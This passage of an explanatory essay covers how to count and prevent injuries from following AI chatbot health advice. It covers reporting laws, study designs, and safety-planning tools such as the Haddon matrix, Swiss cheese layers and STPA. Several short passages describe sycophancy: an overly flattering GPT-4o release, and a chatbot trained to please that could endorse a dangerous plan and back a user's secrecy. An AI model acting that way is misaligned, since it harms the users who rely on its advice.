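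The AI Incident Database barely tracked the official reports. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and shifting one series by up to six months didn't raise it above 0.2. After the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because the press was covering the suspension.

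Abraham and colleagues also tried to correct for late reporting. Driverless-car incidents took 170 days on average to appear in the press, so the latest months always look safer than they were. Health agencies deal with this by "nowcasting", which in its simplest form is

estimated cases = cases reported so far / share normally reported by now.

If a quarter of injuries normally become public within three months, and five injuries that happened three months ago are known, the estimated total is 20. The delay can be longer for chatbot injuries; Bowen Wan's parents, for example, sued about eight months after her death. The correction accounts only for injuries that somebody eventually reports.

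Abraham and colleagues hoped to use corrected counts and a measure of exposure to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They placed 54 per cent of months in the first phase when they used press data, but none when they used official reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Incidents per mile driven appeared to fall while the number of incidents stayed flat, but the fall was small enough to be chance.

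The researchers conclude that experts have to interpret the data, and show that someone who knows the industry can find its main turning points in the press reports. The test was not blind, because they had already analysed the official reports. The method is also easier to apply to cars, where a few companies operate known fleets, than to advice that millions of people receive in private.

### Court files, company logs and medical records

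Lawsuits can reveal the full conversation, which press reports rarely do. But they cover only people who blame a company, find a lawyer and have a loss serious enough to justify suing. A bereaved American family may meet these conditions, but someone who spent one night in hospital usually won't. The number of lawsuits also depends on the law and on publicity, so it may rise even if the number of injuries doesn't.

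Company logs, by contrast, cover every conversation, so they are the best source on exposure, and a developer could use them to find users who report taking something dangerous. But a log ends when the user closes the app, and an injured person may never return. Automatic monitoring also misses problems that should be easier to detect than injuries. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of technical failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Reiter says that companies treat data on use and feedback as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the counts.

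Doctors' published case reports contain reliable medical detail and can give early warning of a new danger. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* points out that case reports can't show how common a harm is, and that doctors don't routinely ask patients about AI. Doctors also tend to publish unusual cases. A journal will accept a report of bromism, but probably not one of a patient who waited two days too long to get care for appendicitis.

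Routine medical records are more promising because they cover ordinary patients. In the Danish study, researchers searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two readers judged that 38 of these patients may have been harmed, or about seven in every 10,000 patients treated. The possible harm was mostly psychological, most often worsening delusions, and the notes can't prove that a chatbot caused it.

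Seven in 10,000 is probably too low, because the search found only patients whose clinician learned of their chatbot use and recorded it. The number of such notes rose over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. So even in medical records, more reports don't necessarily mean more harm.

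Emergency departments and poison centres see the physical injuries. Their records usually include the substance or the fall and how badly the person was hurt, but seldom where the person got the idea. Staff at French poison centres have noticed how many callers mention AI, and Noovo Info reports that they already code every call and pass on the data. Adding a box for AI advice to the call form may be the simplest way to start counting these injuries.

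### A code and a question

American hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10-CM. It has codes for poisonings, falls and even using a hand-held electronic device when injured, but there seems to be no code for having followed advice from AI. The closest precedent may be its codes for patients who deliberately take less medicine than prescribed. One applies when they do so because of money, and another covers every other reason. Wan's case would go under "other reason", which doesn't distinguish following AI advice from disliking the taste.

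Anyone can propose a new code, but CDC, the US public health agency, asks for scientific evidence on how common the condition is and whether its cause is known (*ICD-10-CM Proposal Submission Guidance*). That evidence is hard to supply for something hospitals don't yet record. CDC does consider very specific injuries. Its *Tentative Agenda September 2026* (2026) includes electric shock drowning, which happens when current leaks into water. A code would still achieve little unless staff asked about AI, because coders can use only what is in the patient's record.

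Counting these injuries therefore has to start with a question to the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a psychiatric case report, suggests asking which models patients use, for what purpose, how often and with what effect. Those questions suit a long psychiatric interview but take too long in a crowded emergency department. A shorter version might be: "Before this happened, did advice from any of these affect what you did, or what you decided not to do?" The possible answers would be a health professional, a friend or relative, a website or social media, an AI chatbot or AI search summary, none, and don't know.

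Listing every source of advice avoids steering people towards answering "AI" and shows how AI compares with the alternatives. "Decided not to do" covers stopped medicines and delayed care. "Before this happened" matters most because it excludes advice sought after the event. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a woman who swallowed her husband's antidepressant by mistake and then asked an AI system what to do. It told her to call a poison centre, and specialists there assessed her within minutes. A form that asked only whether she had used AI would wrongly suggest that its advice had harmed her.

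Staff should ask the question once urgent treatment is over, and ask the parent when the patient is a child. They may have to ask more than once, since the bromide patient at first said he took no supplements. True cases are probably rare, so even a few mistaken "yes" answers could outnumber them. Someone should therefore ask to see the conversation after each "yes". Nobody seems to have tested such a question. A few hospitals could try it for some months and check the answers against the chat histories of patients who agree to share them.

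### Who has to report

Britain and many other countries require reports of serious harm from medicines and medical devices, but Reiter found no comparable duty for chatbots. The rules for AI in general cover less than they appear to.

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. "Indirectly" seems broad enough to cover advice that a user acts on. Providers of high-risk systems must report a death within 10 days and other serious harm to health within 15. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate duty, probably more relevant to large chatbots, covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that no rule requires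 the authorities to combine or publish these reports, so the reports may not produce a public count.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an injury counts only if it results from an event such as the theft of a model, a loss of control over it or a catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition, so neither law would have required a report of the bromide poisoning.

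A company also can't report an injury it never hears about, so Reiter would make it easy for users to report harm as well as requiring companies to report it. California's rules for driverless cars suggest a further improvement. If chatbot companies had to publish the number of health conversations along with the injuries they learned of, researchers would at least have both numbers needed to calculate a rate.

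### Injuries that would have happened anyway

Even a complete count of injuries that followed AI advice would not show how many the advice caused. Suppose three in 10,000 people who follow a chatbot's advice about some symptom are injured, and two in 10,000 would have been injured without it. The advice then accounts for one injury in three, but it may be impossible to tell which one from the individual records.

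Prevented injuries are even harder to count, because no injury is recorded. The pregnant woman who got help appears at most as a call to a poison centre, whereas a hospital would have counted her if she had gone without help and become ill. A database of AI incidents can record only harm, so even a chatbot that prevented ten injuries for each one it caused would look purely dangerous. The figure that usually matters for policy is injuries caused minus injuries prevented.

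Comparing people who use chatbots for health with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups differ from the start. Suppose 30 per cent of users and 10 per cent of non-users are already ill, and that 10 per cent of ill people and 1 per cent of healthy people end up in hospital. Then 37 users and 19 non-users per 1,000 will go to hospital, even if the chatbot has no effect. Parikh and colleagues expect this problem in studies of depression, since depressed teenagers may seek out chatbots. The bias can also go the other way. In their survey, people with degrees and high incomes used AI more, and such people tend to be healthier.

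Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would follow teenagers without depression for a year, recording their chatbot use through questionnaires and phone data and adjusting for differences such as family income. The same design could work for injuries. It would provide clearly better evidence than single cases, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. The chatbot would also change during the year, and it answers each person differently, so an hour of use wouldn't be the same exposure for any two people.

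### A study built around a launch date

Changes to a product offer a way round much of this, because users don't choose their date. Google's AI summaries reached France on 23 July 2026. Researchers could compare poisonings before and after that date with poisonings in nearby countries where the summaries didn't change that summer:

net effect = (France after − France before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before).

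If serious poisonings per million people rose from 100 to 103 in France and from 100 to 101 in its neighbours, the estimate would be two extra poisonings per million. The "before" figures should again come from the same months of 2025.

This comparison includes everyone in each country, whether or not they use AI, so it doesn't matter that users differ from non-users. It also captures prevented injuries, because each prevented poisoning lowers the French total. The outcome would have to be something like deaths, intensive care or treatment with an antidote, since calls and ordinary hospital visits could rise simply because the summaries tell healthy people to seek help.

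The study's main weakness is that the effect may be too small to detect. If researchers expect 10,000 serious poisonings, chance alone can move the total by about 200, or 2 per cent, in either direction. If AI advice leads to only one in 100 of the poisonings, the study would probably miss the effect. Other events in France that summer could also affect the result. Researchers could find an effect more easily by studying a specific injury that chatbots are known to give wrong advice about, such as salt imbalance in babies given water, though there would be fewer cases.

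A model update could be used in the same way, but the dates have to be precise. OpenAI's overly flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only days in April 2025, so comparing yearly totals would hide any effect it had on injuries.

The best evidence would come from a company that released a safety change to a random half of its users first. Suppose the old version's advice injures one user in 100,000 each week and the new version halves that rate. With five million users in each half, researchers would expect about 50 injuries a week in one group and 25 in the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They would need permission to link accounts with medical records, and a case definition that could separate these injuries from the many thousands that have nothing to do with AI. People who gave permission might not be typical users, but each would still have been assigned a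 version at random.

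## Choosing among interventions

Developers and regulators have to choose between preventive measures before they have the better counts that would help them do so. The Haddon matrix lists options without ranking them, and the list can be long. *Extending classic Haddon’s matrix for road safety promotion* (Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues, 2019) found 467 factors in road injuries across 57 articles. Removing duplicates and merging similar factors left 76, of which 41 were in the pre-event row.

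### A third dimension

Carol Runyan's third dimension, which dates from 1998, has seven criteria. Hulme and Finch list them as effectiveness, cost, freedom, equity, stigmatisation, preferences and feasibility. Planners can give each option a score on each criterion, give each criterion a weight, and calculate

total = sum of (weight × score).

Runyan has planners choose the criteria and weights before they think of options, which makes it harder to adjust the weights later to suit an option they already prefer. Planners consider feasibility last, because people stop thinking about an idea once someone has called it impossible. One of Runyan's examples was a cigarette that goes out before it can set fire to a sofa. Its prospects were uncertain in 1998, but by 2011 every American state had passed a law requiring such cigarettes.

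Equity can mean treating everyone alike, as with childproof caps, or giving more to people who start with less, as with free smoke detectors for poor households. Stigma is a problem when a measure singles people out, for example by making children declare that they are poor to get a free bicycle helmet.

The table applies the criteria to three measures that might have prevented the bromide poisoning. The scores are illustrative, and 5 is best.

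| Criterion | Model asks for context | Warning notice under every answer | Seller must check the intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Freedom | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Equity | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Stigma | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Preferences | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Feasibility | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| **Total if effectiveness and equity count double** | 32 | 30 | 29 |
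| **Total if they count four times** | 46 | 36 | 47 |

Each measure scores highest under one of the three sets of weights. With equal weights, the notice comes first, although it probably prevents very little. Controlled studies don't support the supposed benefits of disclaimers, according to *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE. The notice comes first because it is cheap and bothers nobody, and these advantages make up for its lack of effect when the scores are added. Planners could avoid this by first discarding any measure that falls below a minimum effectiveness.

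Many of the scores are debatable. Nobody has measured how many injuries a model prevents by asking for context, so that measure's effectiveness score of 4 is based on tests of the model's answers. A developer and a chemical seller would probably disagree about cost, since each would pay for a different measure. The sales check scores low on freedom because it burdens every buyer, but it gives a buyer who doesn't know that bromide is poisonous a chance to make an informed choice. It scores well on equity because it also protects people who use weak chatbots or none. Asking for context could carry more stigma than its score in the table reflects if the model asked only some users about mental illness or drugs.

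Researchers can settle some of these disagreements, for example by asking users what they would accept, but not the question of how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent an injury. Writing the weights down at least lets other people see that choice and challenge it.

A developer working alone will probably leave out some criteria. Stanley and Lettie offer chatbot teams four questions for choosing among 30 safety strategies, such as how many human reviewers they can support and whether they can afford to query a model several times per answer. The questions are sensible and cover cost and feasibility, but not freedom, equity or stigma.

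### A chain of percentages

Effectiveness is easier to discuss as a number of injuries than as a score out of five. One way to estimate it is to follow risky questions through each step that leads to an injury. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Share who reach it | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| People ask risky questions | | 10,000,000 |
| The answer is dangerous | 1% | 100,000 |
| The user tries to act on it | 2% | 2,000 |
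| The user can get the means | 50% | 1,000 |
| The user is seriously hurt | 20% | 200 |

Halving any one of the four percentages leaves 100 injuries, so cutting the means from 50 to 25 per cent has the same effect as cutting dangerous answers from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how far each measure can lower its percentage, and at what cost.

Suppose the three measures have the following effects and yearly costs, also invented.

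| Measure | Effect | Injuries prevented | Cost | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks for context | 60% fewer dangerous answers | 120 | $3 million | $25,000 |
| Warning notice | 5% fewer users act | 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Sales check | 40% fewer users get the means | 80 | $4 million | $50,000 |

The notice costs the least per injury prevented, but it leaves 190 of the 200 injuries. Together, the three measures would leave 200 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 46, because each can prevent only injuries that the others have missed. Adding their separate effects gives 210 prevented injuries, more than the total, because it counts some injuries more than once. Once the model asks for context, the sales check prevents 32 injuries instead of 80, at $125,000 each.

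The chain begins with a question to a chatbot, so it leaves out the other people whom a sales check protects. If the same product hurts 300 of them a year, the check prevents another 120 injuries, and its cost falls to $20,000 per injury prevented, which is less than for the change to the model. An AI company that counts only its own users will undervalue such measures. But a sales check prevents no injuries when the danger doesn't involve a purchase, such as stopping a medicine.

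The 60 per cent cut in dangerous answers needs a similar check. If the developer achieves it by making the model refuse questions, the figure should be lowered to account for any dangerous answers that users then find elsewhere.

### Why the average misleads

The chain assumes that 2 per cent of users act on a dangerous answer, but this average could combine users who behave very differently. Suppose that 10 per cent of dangerous answers go to trusting users, who act on them 11 per cent of the time, and the rest go to cautious users, who act on them 1 per cent of the time. The average is still 2 per cent (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2), and the total is still 200 injuries.

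| | Cautious users | Trusting users |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers acted on | 900 | 1,100 |
| Injuries | 90 | 110 |
| Dangerous answers removed by halving this group's | 45,000 (45% of all) | 5,000 (5% of all) |
| Injuries prevented by halving this group's | 45 (22.5% of all) | 55 (27.5% of all) |

Helping the trusting users would prevent more injuries than helping the cautious users. A developer that judged its progress by counting dangerous answers would still help the cautious users first, because that would reduce the count nine times as much.

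Most tests of chatbots count dangerous answers, usually to single questions from invented users. Bowen Wan, who saw ChatGPT as a friend, was very unlike these invented users. If people like Wan are much more likely to follow advice, a model could improve greatly on these tests without preventing many injuries. Nobody has measured how much more likely some users are to act on advice than others, so the factor of 11 is only a guess. Researchers could estimate it by asking a sample of users what they did after a risky answer.

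### Whole populations and people at high risk

In a 1984 lecture, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the choice between two prevention strategies. A high-risk strategy means finding and protecting the people in most danger, while a population strategy means lowering everyone's risk a little. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* gives a minimum price for alcohol as an example of the population strategy.

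Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In Rose's figures, women aged 40 or over were at least 18 times as likely as women under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But the older women had only about 1 per cent of all babies, so they had 13 per cent of the babies with the condition, while women under 30 had 51 per cent.

In the chatbot example, the small group has most of the injuries. If a group receives a share s of the dangerous answers, it has most of the injuries when its members are more than

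(1 − s) / s

times as likely as other users to be hurt by one. For a group that receives 10 per cent of the answers, the threshold is nine, and the trusting users are 11 times as likely to be hurt.

Most risk factors are much weaker than this. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* recommends focusing on the children at greatest risk to make prevention most efficient. The strongest social factor mentioned earlier, being in protective care, raised the odds of injury by 43 per cent. If the risk rises by about as much, a group with this factor would need to include about 41 per cent of all children before it accounted for most of the injuries. Helping these children first may still be fair, and it would prevent somewhat more injuries per child, but most injured children would be outside the programme.

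High-risk strategies also depend on predicting who will fall ill, which Rose thought doctors did badly. In a British study of heart disease, men with risk factors made up 15 per cent of the participants and had 32 per cent of the heart attacks, so about two-thirds of the attacks happened to other men.

A chatbot may have an advantage here, because it can respond to a risky situation without labelling the person. Suppose it takes extra care whenever a user plans to change a medicine or hide something from a doctor, and that this rule picks out 80 per cent of trusting users' questions and 5 per cent of everyone else's. If both groups get dangerous answers equally often, the chatbot would take extra care over one question in eight, and halving the dangerous answers to those questions would prevent about 46 injuries. That is slightly more than halving dangerous answers for all the cautious users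 would prevent.

The population strategy can reach millions of people who were never going to be hurt, so even a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. Rose's example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a large trial, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Similarly, if a new safety rule applied to all 10 million risky questions and hurt one user in 50,000, perhaps by delaying urgent advice, it would cause 200 injuries, as many as the whole chain.

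Rose distinguished between removing a harmful exposure, which is usually safe, and adding a new form of protection, which needs good evidence of safety. Correcting a false statement about bromide removes a hazard. Making a chatbot send everyone with a certain symptom to hospital adds a new protection, so developers should test it for harm as well as benefit.

Passive protection avoids the need to find high-risk people, because it covers them along with everyone else.

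### What separate cells miss

Wan's case showed one problem with treating the cells of the matrix as independent. The chain treats its steps as independent too, which some safety engineers think is a serious mistake. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argued that models built on a sequence of events handle feedback poorly. She also criticised the assumption that accidents come from uncontrolled energy, because wrong information can now lead to physical losses too. Haddon's theory can accommodate this, since bromide still did the physical damage in Wan's case. But a search for dangerous chemicals alone would not have led anyone to examine the conversation.

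A measure that looks excellent in the chain could fail because users change their behaviour in response. If a developer halves the number of dangerous answers but users then check less, so that the share who act on a dangerous answer rises from 2 to 4 per cent, there will still be 200 injuries.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a car crash with a similar problem. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car, on Autopilot, failed to brake for a truck. US investigators accepted that both drivers had made errors, but also found that the car's design had let its driver rely too much on the automation and stop paying attention for long periods. A matrix would put the driver's inattention in one column and the car's limitations in another, although each made the other more dangerous. It is not known whether people check a chatbot's advice less as it improves,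 and developers should measure this before assuming that better answers will reduce injuries in proportion.

Leveson's other main objection is that accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded for landing. The vibration set off the touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air and the craft crashed. Repairing or improving any single part might not have helped, because the fault lay in how the parts worked together. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) concludes more generally that safety is a property of the whole system and can almost never be judged from one component.

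The bromide poisoning may have been an accident of this kind, since ChatGPT's statement may have been true and the seller supplied what the man ordered.

### Layers with holes in the same place

The Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of several protections working together. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each defence to a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. The next slice usually covers a hole, so an accident happens only when holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, the immediate mistakes of people such as nurses or pilots. Others come from latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can go years without causing harm. Reason argues that people can deal with active failures one at a time, but latent conditions will keep producing more.

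*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to a drawing on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. The psychologist James Reason was trying to explain how errors lead to accidents. The nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the overlapping layers, and Reason added the holes.

Stanley and Lettie apply the model to chatbots. Their plan against bad advice has a layer at each of six stages, from receiving the question to presenting the answer. The layers include rejecting questions on certain topics, using answers that people have approved in advance, taking the majority answer from several models, and having an expert check the result. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes another layer, an automatic check that releases an answer about health only when two risk scores are low enough.

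Layered interventions look impressive on paper because their failure rates multiply when the layers fail independently. If three such layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases, only one case in 1,000 gets past all three. But if something disables every layer at once in 5 per cent of cases, such as a user hiding the plan from everyone, about 50 cases in 1,000 get through. This can happen even if each layer still misses only 10 per cent of cases overall.

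Different chatbots seem to share some weaknesses. In the test by Draelos and colleagues, all four chatbots failed on nine of the 222 questions. Given how often each one failed, there would have been at most about four such questions if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among models would therefore help, but less than it would if they failed independently.

Extra layers can also create new faults. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for the other. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions. Similarly, in a chatbot with many filters, one filter could remove an emergency instruction that another had added.

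Leveson criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that the layers are independent. This is a fair criticism of the drawing, but less so of Reason's text, in which one bad decision by managers can weaken many defences. Training a chatbot to please its users could be a latent condition of this kind. It might make the chatbot agree with a dangerous plan, stop recommending a doctor and support the user's wish for secrecy, which would weaken three defences at once.

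Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model as a picture that people from different professions can discuss. They note that Reason never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment could disprove. But they also describe a survey which found that health professionals who used the model understood it in different ways. Only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer.

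### Looking for unsafe actions

Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain for working engineers. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide it into four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and for whom.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, with the actions each one takes and the feedback it receives.
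3. Look for ways in which each action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong. The table applies this checklist to a chatbot's advice to get medical help.

| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The chatbot reassures someone who has a serious symptom |
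| Incorrect | It suggests a routine appointment for an emergency |
| Mistimed | It mentions the ambulance only after the user has become confused |
| In the wrong order | It asks for a full medical history before giving urgent instructions |
| Prolonged | It keeps telling a healthy person to call a poison centre |
| Stopped early | It drops the advice after some weeks, as Scott Winters alleges |

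A matrix would probably have just one entry here, "advises the user to get help". The checklist shows that a developer also has to make sure the advice lasts.

STPA also examines what information each controller can get. Dobbe writes that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate model of what it controls. A chatbot is weakest at observing, because it gets information about what happened after its advice only if the user returns and describes it. The chatbot could therefore ask about the results the next time a user who planned something risky comes back.

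STPA doesn't solve the problem of choosing, though. Rismani and colleagues point out that it doesn't focus on how likely a risk is, so it can produce another long list. They contrast it with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which analysts score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. The ranking is questionable because very different failures can get the same score. If their detection scores are equal, a failure with a severity of 10 and a likelihood of 2 ranks the same as one with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 10, although the first might kill someone and the second might cause a rash.

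STPA also takes a lot of work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes this effort, rather than the method's value, as the main limit on its use. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies, and concluded that methods like STPA could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. AI may reduce the effort, since *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found language models effective at working through the checklist. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* points out that an AI tool for safety analysis can itself fail in ways that affect safety, so it needs its own analysis.

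The best defence of the matrix is that it was only meant for finding options. *Pedestrian Safety Among High School Runners*, a study of young runners hit by cars, notes that injury researchers commonly use it to brainstorm. A group can complete one in an afternoon without diagramming the whole system. On this view, it is unfair to criticise the matrix for leaving out feedback, because it was not meant to describe how the system works.

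The defence works only if people fill in the whole grid. The runners' study focused on the pre-event phase and two of the four columns, the runner and the social environment. It therefore left out the design of cars and roads, where Haddon would have expected some of the best measures.

Hulme and Finch recommend using systems methods alongside the traditional ones, and for chatbots this need not take much work. A team could use the matrix to collect options, discard the weak ones with a rough chain calculation, and run the full STPA only on the few that remain. For each of those, the team should ask which other protections the measure might weaken. For example, a chatbot that asks excellent questions might persuade some users that they no longer need a pharmacist.
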